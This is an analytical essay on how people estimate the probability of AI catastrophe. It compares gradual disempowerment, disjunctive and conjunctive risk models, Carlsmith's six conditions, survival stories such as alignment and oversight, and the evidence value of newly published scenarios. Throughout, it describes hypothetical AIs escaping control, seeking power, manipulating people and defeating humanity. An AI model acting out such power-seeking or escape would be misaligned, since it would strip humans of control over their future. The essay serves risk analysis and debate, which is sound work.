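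Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection soon after the paper appeared, though he said he hadn't read it closely. If developers could align AI with individual people at little extra cost, he argued, anyone with property could have an AI representative as capable as any rival's, so people as a group should keep roughly the share of power they started with. Bribery and lobbying would mostly move power from some people to others. Shareholders and ministers would also ask their AI advisers whether a new arrangement would sideline them, and reject it if so. Greenblatt was much more worried that a small group of people would use AI to grab power, which he considered a different threat with different remedies.

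Another commenter argued that gradual disempowerment is unlikely as long as developers can stop AI from lying egregiously, AI doesn't gain strong property rights, and the great powers don't fight an all-out war. He thought that if any of these conditions failed, the result would be disastrous in many other ways too. If so, much of the credence in gradual disempowerment belongs to futures that a careful person had already counted as dangerous.

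Part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the scenario can happen even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. It would depend on misalignment only if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Davidson answered that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The two would therefore still disagree about the risk even if they agreed on what "aligned" means.

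Kulveit also questioned whether owners would keep what they own. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people without wages would depend on that state far more than people do now. Another defender of the paper pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit gave the British monarchy as an example of power that exists only in name. The tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how it is spent. One reader objected that English kings gave up their power because of violence or the threat of it, citing the execution of Charles I, and thought the history looked more like a conventional AI takeover than a gradual one.

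The sharpest disagreement is over how much power a group gives up by keeping people in charge. A commenter who sided with the paper imagined two teams of people and AI that compete for a week, after which only the stronger survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its people must remain in charge. The commenter expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. This follows if the extra condition slows the second team down and a small lead is decisive. Greenblatt had assumed that aligned AI could run everything on its owners' behalf, with almost no loss of power from keeping them in charge. A reader who is unsure how large *r* should be could start by asking which assumption is closer to the truth.

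Davidson adds that people could notice a gradual process and respond to it with help from AI. The authors doubt that seeing the problem would be enough. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people often see a disaster coming, such as a world war, and still can't coordinate to stop it. Another author expected some leaders to accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then takes over. Other leaders would then have to accept similar terms to keep up.

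### Discovering a danger and redefining one

People who agree about what AI will do might still disagree about which outcomes are catastrophes. In the bad future Davidson considers most likely, a few hundred people control everything and everyone else has lost their influence. It is unclear whether humanity has lost control of its future in that case.

Kulveit and colleagues face the same issue with relative disempowerment, which they write would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level. Suppose the person in the worked example had already given 20 of their 78 points of named survival to futures in which people live well but AI decides everything. If the paper persuades them to call those futures catastrophic, their total for catastrophe rises from 16% to 36%, although they don't think any future has become more likely.

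One way to tell a discovery from a redefinition is to imagine bets on concrete events, such as how many people will be alive in 2100 or whether elections will still change governments. If a new scenario changes the odds a person would accept on any of these bets, it is a discovery; otherwise it is a redefinition.

Reading about gradual disempowerment may do both at once. Suppose the person also learns something about the world from the paper. They now assign 8 of the other 58 points of named survival to outcomes where people are comfortable but powerless, and 5 of the original 20 points to hunger or extinction. The table compares a narrow definition of catastrophe, which covers only extinction and the loss of basic necessities, with a wide one that also covers comfortable powerlessness.

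| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| Total before reading | 16% | 36% |
| Total after reading | 21% | 44% |

The paper raised the person's risk estimate by only 5 points on the narrow definition, or 8 on the wide one. If they report 16% before and 44% afterwards, the rest of the 28-point increase comes from the change of definition, not from new risk.

Someone who already used the wide definition might also have mistakenly counted comfortable powerlessness as survival because it sounded pleasant. Reclassifying it as catastrophe would correct their old estimate. The worked example's definition includes a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, so the person arguably should have started at 36%.

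Duvenaud's 70–80% estimate of "doom" depends heavily on which outcomes he counts as doom. He told Wiblin that he means almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100. People might not literally be dead, but might exist only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he thought a future full of intelligent beings competing with one another was good, even if people found it ugly. Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, though his expectations about the future are the same in both answers. The remaining risk is mainly that a single stable power gets its values wrong and locks them in.

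Others think such a future could be good. When Kulveit announced the paper on an online forum, Matthew Barnett replied that gradual and peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people regret. Someone who agrees with Barnett could accept everything the paper predicts about a peaceful loss of influence without changing their total credence in catastrophe. Mowshowitz accepts that being succeeded by AI could in principle turn out well, but thinks this would be very hard to achieve, especially if people lost control unintentionally.

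The definition also determines when a catastrophe happens. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when everyone dies from the earlier moment when humanity can no longer prevent it. If people permanently lose control in 2090 and die out in 2120, that future counts toward an estimate of permanent loss of control by 2100 but not toward an estimate of extinction by that date.

### Counting each future once

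After deciding what counts as a catastrophe, a person still has to divide catastrophes among routes without counting any twice. Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree for omnicide does this by putting each future under the first of five headings that fits, starting with unintentional omnicide. For example, a future in which both a state and an AI meant to kill goes under states. An omnicide counts as intentional even if the killers didn't mean everyone to die, as when a government attacks one country and the war kills nearly everybody.

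Every omnicide falls under exactly one of the five headings, so their probabilities add up to the probability of omnicide. Critch's 35% and 50% can likewise be added because the second figure covers only futures not counted in the first.

The order of the headings affects how large each one looks when each future is counted only under the first heading it matches. Out of 100 equally likely futures, for example, 30 might match heading A and 40 might match heading B, with 10 matching both. Listing A first gives 30 to A and 30 to B, while listing B first gives 40 to B and 20 to A. The total is 60 either way. To find out what a new scenario adds, a person therefore has to list it after every route they had already counted.

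Critch's sum and the decision tree list their headings in different orders. Suppose an AI escapes human control and its factories poison the air, without anyone intending to kill. In Critch's sum this counts as loss of control, because that route comes first, but in the tree it counts as unintentional omnicide. Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanization therefore doesn't give the probability of the tree's first heading.

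The taxonomy's example of unintentional omnicide is a version of gradual disempowerment that ends in mass death. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all the jobs, and outnumber human voters. In more and more places, solar panels earn more than crops, so machines cover the farmland with them, and most of the remaining people starve. If the robots had instead kept people fed but powerless, the taxonomy would exclude the scenario, because it covers only killing. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates for the same reason.

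The tree shows where a scenario belongs but comes with no probabilities. Suppose one reader had given unintentional omnicide 1% because they couldn't imagine how it might happen, and another had given it 5% because new industries often have harmful side effects that nobody planned. After reading about the solar panels, both think 5% is right. The first reader moves 4 percentage points from survival to unintentional omnicide, which raises their total risk estimate by the same amount. The second reader's total doesn't change, but they now have a clearer idea of what part of their 5% might look like.

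## Many paths to catastrophe: the disjunctive argument and its critics

A person can count every future once and still be struck by how many routes to catastrophe writers have described. The disjunctive argument treats that number as a reason for a high total:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes.
2. Any one of these routes would be enough.
3. Each has a real chance of happening.
4. The routes don't largely coincide, so most futures that contain one of them don't contain the others.
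5. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore high.

A disjunction ("A or B or C") is true if any of its parts is true, while a conjunction ("A and B and C") is true only if all of them are. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this distinction to disasters. A disaster that any one of several conditions would cause is at least as probable as the most likely condition, while a disaster that requires all of them together is at most as probable as the least likely one.

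Given these bounds, someone who assigns 5% to each of five routes can infer only that the total is between 5% and 25%. Critch and Tsimerman call it "tautological" that humanity must prevent all five kinds of omnicide they describe to survive, and this would be just as true if each kind had a probability of one in a million. Showing that the total is high requires evidence about how likely the routes are and how much they overlap.

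### Sotala's routes and Soares's hurdles

Most early discussion of AI risk assumed a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly object that such a specific story needs many details to come true. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, answered this objection with variations on the story. An AI might not need superintelligence if it was good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it to make money, or because they trusted it. It could even remain officially an adviser, at a company where nobody dared to ignore its advice. If several AIs existed, each might strike early despite poor odds, for fear that another would strike first.

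Sotala's summary table lists two levels of advantage over humanity, four sources of capability, three ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and either one AI or many. Even without the finer divisions, that makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. But they all refine one broad possibility, that an AI gains enough power to do enormous harm, so their number alone is no reason to give it more credence. Sotala doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations. He counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people, which includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

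Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over people and points out that they aren't mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power could then find a way to make itself far more powerful, and that future would fit two of the four.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approaches the argument from the other side, by listing what has to go right. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, from misaligned AI alone. He sorts his requirements under three headings:

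- **The state of the world:** a leading organisation must know of a way to use AGI that would keep the world from being destroyed, and must have enough time to align the system before it acts. Governments must not get in the way.
- **The technical work:** researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation that gets there first:** its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

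This argument is disjunctive because saying that A, B and C must all go right is the same as saying that we are ruined if any one of them goes wrong. If there were ten independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the probability of meeting them all would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The probability of ruin would then be about 89%, even though humanity would be likely to meet any single requirement.

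### What overlap does to the total

Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% probability. If no two of them can happen together, the total risk is 25%. If they are independent, humanity escapes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total is 22.6%. If they always happen together, the total is 5%, because the list contains five descriptions of the same futures. A sixth route at 5% adds 5 percentage points in the first case, 3.9 in the second and nothing in the third.

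The disjunctive argument is hard to refute one scenario at a time. If the five routes are independent, a critic who proves that one of them is impossible lowers the total only from 22.6% to 18.5%.

Real routes probably have causes in common, though. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world handles AI incompetently, in which case each route has a probability of 20%. If the world is competent, each has a probability of 1.25%. Every route still has an overall probability of

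0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%.

If the routes are otherwise independent, the total for five of them is

0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9875⁵) = 18.3%.

A sixth route raises this by about 2.25 points, to 20.6%. It adds less than an independent route would because it matters only in futures where humanity has escaped the other five, and the world is competent in most of those. Given that humanity has escaped five routes, the chance that the world is incompetent falls from 20% to 8%, which lowers the chance of the sixth route from 5% to 2.8%.

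The differences grow as the list of routes gets longer. In the table, every route has an overall probability of 5%. The fourth row describes a world that avoids every route if it is competent and has a 25% chance of catastrophe from each if it isn't.

| How the routes are related | Total for 5 routes | Total for 6 | Total for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Independent | 22.6% | 26.5% | 64.2% |
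| Common cause, with some risk in a competent world | 18.3% | 20.6% | 37.6% |
| Common cause, with no risk in a competent world | 15.3% | 16.4% | 19.9% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the fourth row, the total can never pass 20%, the chance that the world is incompetent, however many routes anyone describes.

Soares agrees that his requirements are correlated, since a world able to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. He concedes that no list of problems can push his credence in survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence, but he thinks that chance is small. He cites the American government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests, and calls it wishful thinking to expect that a frightening AI incident would bring people to their senses.

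His estimate therefore depends much more on his view of human competence than on the number of requirements. He says that rapid growth in humanity's competence about AGI is the one known variable that could defeat his whole argument. A newly described problem can hardly change an estimate like his. If someone puts ruin at 92% and reserves 6 of the other 8 points for futures in which humanity is competent enough to cope with anything, a new problem could add at most 2 points, however serious it was. An estimate of 16% could rise much further, but anyone who holds it also has to ask whether the new scenario threatens a competent world or only a world that was already in trouble.

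### Whether each route is enough

A route adds its full probability to the total only if it is certain to end in catastrophe. In a comment on Soares's post, titotal objected that the post treats the victory of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating this as a premise. titotal also pointed out that an AI might do things people don't want without causing extinction. If developers have an 80% chance of failing to align AI, and a misaligned AI has a 25% chance of defeating humanity, the risk is 20%, but leaving out the second step would put it at 80%.

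Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons to expect an AI victory. He thinks deliberate design should do far better at science than human brains, which evolution never selected for it. He noted that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. He also noted that in the board game Go, a professional last beat the best AI only a year after an AI first beat a professional. He called this a strong hint rather than a proof. Go has fixed rules and no laboratories or armies, so it is weaker evidence about a conflict in the physical world than about abstract reasoning.

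Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, raises a similar objection to a different argument for AI risk. Nation-states have conflicting goals and want power, but we don't usually infer that they will destroy humanity. Showing that they would requires describing a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of a certain kind of leader. Svarc also thinks it plausible that many kinds of AI would find some power useful, but much less plausible that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by seeking power even if that meant destroying humanity. A parent needs some resources to look after their children, but doesn't always do better by acquiring more.

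In a reply to several critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but think the comparison with states is too reassuring. States deter one another because they can inflict comparable damage, and people may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. Svarc's objection is therefore strongest for scenarios in which AI is only moderately stronger than people. In those cases, a new scenario that supplies a mechanism can reasonably raise the total probability of catastrophe, because the lack of one was the reason for doubt.

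Another critic, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that each part of a disjunctive argument needs its own chain of assumptions. The argument in question was that humanity is doomed if any one of three things is true: it has less than 20 years to prepare for AGI, alignment isn't "pretty easy", or researchers don't pursue alignment competently. The first condition is enough only if doom is likely even when alignment is easy and competent researchers are working on it, and the critic saw no reason to believe that. One would have to add, for example, that AI systems will by default care nothing for human survival and will want as much influence as they can get, which already assumes most of the conclusion.

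The defender answered that people may have only two years, and that nobody is close to solving any of the four problems he considered essential: two technical parts of alignment, misuse, and coordination among many AIs. He added that a critic has to defeat every part of a disjunction. This holds only once someone has shown that each part leads to catastrophe. An unsolved problem is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish how likely disaster is if the other problems are solved.

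A sceptic who reread Soares's post had a simpler complaint, that Soares says a lot about what he believes but offers few mechanisms or counter-considerations. Soares does call his list a toy model and says his real views are more subtle. The list explains why someone who shares his opinions about each requirement would expect ruin, but it gives readers who disagree little reason to change their minds.

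### Conjunctions inside disjunctions

One can describe any event as a disjunction or a conjunction of any number of parts, so the form alone is little evidence of whether the event is likely. Ten independent conditions with a probability of 99% each will all hold with a probability of about 90%, while a long disjunction of unlikely parts can still be unlikely.

A forum post replying to Soares makes this point and then goes through some of his requirements. Its author thinks one of them is more than 95% likely to be met if the others are. Another is that people who work on alignment have a central role in building AGI, which the author thinks has more or less happened. Adding requirements like these to the list barely lowers the chance of survival.

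The same author describes AI risk as conjunctive within each project and disjunctive across projects. For a single AGI to cause doom directly, four things have to happen, with these probabilities for the first AGI:

- The AGI pursues goals in a way that gives it a motive to take over if it is misaligned (35%).
- Its developers fail to align it (25%, given the motive).
- It gets access to the outside world (75%, given both of the above).
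- It is powerful enough to succeed (80%, given all of the above).

These multiply to 5.25%. Much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% multiply to about 45%, so even then humanity would probably survive the first AGI. But companies will build many AGIs, and the author's overall estimate is about 25%. Five or six independent projects at 5.25% each would reach that total. The author expects later projects to be safer and their outcomes to be highly correlated, so it would take more than that.

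A new scenario can affect this model at either level. The farm-software scenario gives a misaligned AI another way to win, so it might raise the 80%. A scenario in which small groups can build AGI in secret would increase the number of projects without making any given project more dangerous. A person using this model would have to find the number each scenario affects and recalculate, rather than add the scenario as a separate entry.

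### Carlsmith's six conditions

The best-known conjunctive model of AI risk comes from Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power. He estimated the probability of six conditions, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

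| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended | 65% | 13.5% |
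| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | **5.1%** |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure was much too low.

Critics often accuse such models of a "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. People who multiply probabilities across many stages tend to forget that a candidate who survives the first few has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should be higher. They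 also tend to avoid probabilities near 100% and to overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier stages, because the product is then exactly the probability that all of them happen. But small errors compound. Six stages at 90% give 53%, while six at 80% give 26%, and few people can tell a 90% chance from an 80% one when judging how machines that don't exist yet will behave. Critics can also misread a stage. One mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents, and another reader replied that this was false as stated. Carlsmith's 80% is the probability that there will be strong incentives to build a particular kind of system.

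Soares anticipates the charge that he commits the same fallacy in reverse, by multiplying the chances that many things go right. Ignoring correlation usually makes the risk look too low in a conjunctive model of catastrophe and too high in a conjunctive model of survival.

A new scenario can enter Carlsmith's model in two ways. The first is by raising the probability of one of its conditions. Suppose a reader gave the fifth condition 40% because they could think of few ways for an AI to overpower humanity, then raised it to 50% after reading about an AI that threatens the harvest. The model multiplies the probabilities of its conditions, so this 10-point increase raises the total by a quarter, from 5.1% to 6.4%, or 1.3 points.

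The other way is for the scenario to reveal a route that the model left out. If farm software fails by accident and everyone starves, no AI has sought power, and several of Carlsmith's conditions may be false. The same is true of some versions of gradual disempowerment. Adjusting the six numbers can't account for these futures, so the reader has to add them separately. If 2% of the futures that avoid Carlsmith's kind of catastrophe end in one of these others, the total is 5.1% + 94.9% × 2% = 7.0%. Carlsmith presented his figure as the risk from power-seeking AI, so an omitted route doesn't make it wrong, but it does mean the figure isn't a complete P(doom).

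These disputes stem from a disagreement about the default outcome. One forum commenter rejected Carlsmith's estimate because it assumes that people will be fine unless a list of things goes wrong, and asked what justifies that assumption. An opponent replied that nobody had made a good case for the opposite default, either. The default determines how to count futures that nobody has thought of. They count as survival when someone lists the conditions for catastrophe, as Smith did with his list of dangers, and as catastrophe when someone lists the conditions for survival.

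### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, deliberately start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
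- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. It excludes futures in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, so it is narrower than "catastrophe" in the worked example.

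Cappelen and colleagues calculate the total risk by multiplying together the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is 6.25% (0.5⁴) if each story has a 50% chance of success, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They reject the last figure as far too optimistic and consider a risk of at least 5% hard to avoid. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive would have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed to get below 5%.

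Here the many paths lead to survival, so adding another lowers the total risk. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the risk, from 6.25% to 3.125%. An optimist can therefore use the same reasoning as Sotala and object that a pessimist has to rule out every way for things to go well. Because both sides can argue this way, counting paths can't settle their disagreement.

A newly described catastrophe affects this model by making a survival story less likely. If a reader lowers alignment's chance from 50% to 45%, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 6.9%. The new scenario may also show that a survival story would not guarantee safety even if it came true. Vredenburgh points to risks that build up gradually, as when banks become more fragile for years before something sets off a financial crisis. AI could weaken many connected institutions in this way without becoming extremely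 powerful, so a technical plateau might not end the danger.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI able to cause extinction over a long period would count as powerful enough to rule out a technical plateau. This keeps their definition intact, but the reader still has to redo some arithmetic. Suppose 2 of the 50 percentage points assigned to technical plateau belong to futures in which the collapse of fragile institutions destroys humanity. If the reader only cuts the plateau to 48% and leaves the other stories at 50% each, the total probability of destruction rises to 6.5%. But all 2 points end in destruction, so the correct total is 8.25%. The reader also has to lower the chances of the later stories, because they fail in all the reclassified futures.

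### Dividing the stories more finely

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone who is indifferent about each story should end up above 6.25%. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the overseers are aligned. Oversight therefore divides into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, the first kind is unavailable. Someone who considered the two kinds equally likely should halve oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25%, and the total becomes

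0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Dividing oversight into three kinds, one of which depends on a research ban that has also failed, brings the total to 10.4%.

The point about dependence is a good one, but the numbers depend on how one divides the kinds of oversight. Suppose someone splits the methods that don't need aligned AI into human inspectors, physical off switches and limits on computer chips, and gives these three and the kind that needs aligned AI equal shares. Losing the kind that needs aligned AI then removes only a quarter of the 50%, and the total is 7.8%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle of giving equal shares is controversial. Also, the original 50% was supposed to be the chance of successful oversight given that alignment had failed, so a careful person would already have excluded any method that needed aligned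 AI, and the finer division would not change their estimate.

An attempt at one survival story can also change the chance of another. Grossi imagines that an accident frightens people into trying to ban AI research, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. The attempted ban has left people with outdated methods of oversight. Giving each story a fixed probability hides this effect, because the chance that oversight works depends on whether people tried another approach first, and on whether it failed.

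### A residual survival story

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a catch-all entry for "other survival stories". In Grossi's example, giving this entry a 50% chance lowers P(doom) to 3.125%, but if it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible number or range for the catch-all, and so none for P(doom) either, except on the condition that the catch-all is left out.

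But the second step doesn't follow from the first. Someone who gave the catch-all 50% can keep it there when they learn what it contains. Each of the four stories then needs about a 16% chance of success, given that the others have failed, and the total stays at 3.125%. The fall to 0.39% comes from giving each new survival story additional credence, which is the same mistake as adding 3 points for every new catastrophe. Grossi's other complaint still holds, though, because nothing in the example justifies the 50%.

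Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, doesn't think a residual entry helps. Even when a list logically covers a scenario, a person who didn't think about that scenario when making the estimate can leave it out entirely. Dung's example is a future with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none destroys humanity because the others would stop it. This could count as oversight, but a person who pictured oversight as engineers with an off switch probably gave this scenario no credence.

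Dung therefore treats the result of the survival-story method as an upper bound on the risk, since the method leaves out overlooked ways to survive. Adding up the probabilities of known routes to catastrophe, without counting any future twice, gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

In the worked example, the lower bound is the 12% for named catastrophe, and the upper bound is 22%, which also includes the entire general catch-all. When someone describes a new route at 3%, the lower bound rises to 15%. If those 3 points come from the general catch-all, the upper bound stays at 22%, so the new scenario only narrows the range. If they come from named survival, the upper bound rises to 25%. The second case shows that the bounds aren't guaranteed, because the old upper bound assumed that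 everything counted as survival really was survival.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that their estimate is, in principle, an upper bound, and are happy to add a fifth story for worlds with many AIs. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You consider illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels. You may have missed something, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on your list. We can trust that list because we have all seen many people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, or fail to, so there is much less reason to trust a list of stories about AI.

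### A large revision without a new route

A blogger's two estimates, a year apart, show how much the structure of a model can matter. Both start from a list of 11 claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "superalignment is a tractable problem", where superalignment means aligning superintelligent AI. Anyone who rejects doom is supposed to accept at least one of them. In June 2025 the blogger gave a probability to each claim and combined them into a 30.63% chance of doom. This seemed too high, so the blogger multiplied it by three factors:

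- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had all failed.
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, considered the risk tiny.
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried.

The product of the three is 0.09, and the result was 2.76%. In 2026, the blogger gave the earlier figures as 37.5% and 3.38%.

By then the estimate from the 11 claims had risen to 42.22%, though the blogger had added no new route to catastrophe to the list. AI agents had improved a great deal, and AI systems had taken actions that they admitted were wrong. Several alarming but limited incidents partly offset the increase, because they led the blogger to raise the chance that people would catch a rogue AI in time, from 20% to 30%.

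The much larger change was in the adjustment. The blogger dropped the factor for failed predictions, since nobody could have lived to record a correct one, and the factor for untroubled developers, since many developers had now given public warnings. In place of the factor for superforecasters came a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median estimate of 0.88% and 40% on the blogger's own figure. The superforecasters had estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a lower bar than extinction. The new result was

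0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

One can separate the two changes by applying each adjustment to each of the blogger's starting figures:

| Estimate from the 11 claims | With the 2025 adjustment | With the 2026 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 30.63% (as first published) | **2.76%** | 12.8% |
| 37.5% (as restated later) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.22% (2026) | 3.8% | **17.42%** |

Nearly all of the rise from 2.76% to 17.42% came from the new method. With the old adjustment, the total would have been only 3.8%.

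The adjustment also determines how much any future scenario can add. If a new route raises the estimate from the 11 claims by 10 points, the total rises by 0.9 points under the old method and 4 under the new one. Under the old method, the total could never have exceeded 9%, even if the blogger had become certain that all 11 claims were false. Factors of this kind are meant to multiply odds rather than probabilities, and multiplying odds would not have capped the total this way.

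## What the discovery of a scenario is evidence of

The route to catastrophe that a new scenario describes and the fact that somebody found it are separate pieces of information. Suppose a friend tells the person in the worked example that a researcher has published a plausible new route, but the friend can't remember what it was. The person can't check the mechanism or work out which old possibility it divides, but they can still ask how surprising the news is.

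The news is evidence of danger only if it was more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Call a world dangerous if AI will in fact cause a catastrophe by 2100, and safe if it won't. Suppose somebody would publish a plausible new scenario with probability 0.95 in a dangerous world and 0.8 in a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, the person's total rises from 16% to

(0.16 × 0.95) / (0.16 × 0.95 + 0.84 × 0.8) = 0.152 / 0.824 = 18.4%.

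The total rises because people who look for weaknesses are a little more likely to find a convincing one in a world that has fatal weaknesses than in a safe one. It rises only slightly because people can find plausible scenarios in safe worlds too. Some of these scenarios have a flaw that nobody has noticed, and others describe things that could have happened but never will. If people were equally likely to find a convincing weakness in either kind of world, the total would stay at 16%.

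The person would learn more if nobody published a plausible new scenario. That outcome has a probability of 0.05 in a dangerous world and 0.2 in a safe one, so the total would fall to 4.5%.

Applying the same reasoning to ten publications would raise the total from 16% to 51.5%. That would be correct only if the publications were independent of one another within each kind of world, and they aren't, because many scenarios come from the same writers. After the first few publications, the person mainly learns from each new one that these writers are inventive, which they would be in either kind of world.

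The news also loses most of its value as evidence once the person reads the scenario. It was an indirect sign that the mechanism was sound, and now they can examine the mechanism directly. If they give the new route 3 points because of what the scenario describes, they shouldn't add another 2.4 because somebody published it.

### Who was looking, and for what

The harder people look for catastrophe scenarios, the more likely they are to find a new one, even if AI is safe. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in January 2023 that the search has been one-sided. A small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, he wrote, and no community has put the same effort into arguments against. He put the risk at around 10% and was disputing estimates such as 80% by 2070.

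A one-sided search can mislead. Suppose there are 20 routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe and 20 equally important obstacles in its way. Many people look for routes and find 60% of them, while a few look for obstacles and find 15%. The published lists then contain 12 routes and 3 obstacles, a ratio of four to one, although the true ratio is one to one. Dividing each count by the share found, 12/0.6 and 3/0.15, gives 20 of each. Nobody knows the real shares, but a reader can at least ask how many people have looked for routes and for obstacles, and for how long.

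The same allowance applies to a single discovery. In this table, the total starts at 16% and the probabilities are again invented.

| News | Probability in a dangerous world | Probability in a safe world | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that looks for dangers full-time publishes another one | 0.99 | 0.97 | **16.3%** |
| Somebody publishes a plausible new scenario | 0.95 | 0.80 | **18.4%** |
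| A sceptic sets out to show that AI is harmless and finds a new danger instead | 0.06 | 0.04 | **22.2%** |
| Experts attack a scenario for a year and find no serious flaw | 0.40 | 0.20 | **27.6%** |

Sempere quotes a discussion among members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compared the debate about AI to Christian apologetics. More people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so apologists have a ready answer to every common objection, and their side can look stronger even to a fair-minded reader. People who think AI risk is nonsense usually work on something else. Their arguments would probably be weak if you asked for them on the spot, but might be much better after years of work. The forecasters accepted that this doesn't show who is right, since defenders of evolution have also compiled long lists of answers to creationists, and they are correct.

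One reader of Sempere's post commented that, in their experience, takeover stories about nanotechnology or engineered germs rarely deal with the practical difficulties. The AI needs materials and a good laboratory, its designs may not work the first time, and people may fight back or cut the power. Some of these difficulties would block many plans at once, which limits how much an AI gains by having many plans to choose from.

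Another commenter thought sceptics might have spent more effort overall, though only the shallow effort needed to win an argument at the office. This commenter also argued that a lopsided search matters less as a field gets older. One side working ten times as hard makes a large difference in the search for the tenth argument, but a much smaller one in the search for the thousandth. Readers can also examine the arguments themselves, whoever proposed them.

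Who proposed a scenario doesn't affect whether its mechanism would work. Whether one software fault could stop every harvester, for example, depends on the harvesters. But readers can judge only the arguments that have been written down, so if nobody has worked out the best objection to a scenario, a reader can assess it fairly and still overrate it. Each scenario that is really new also shows that the search for dangers was unfinished, and the search for obstacles, which is less popular, is probably unfinished too.

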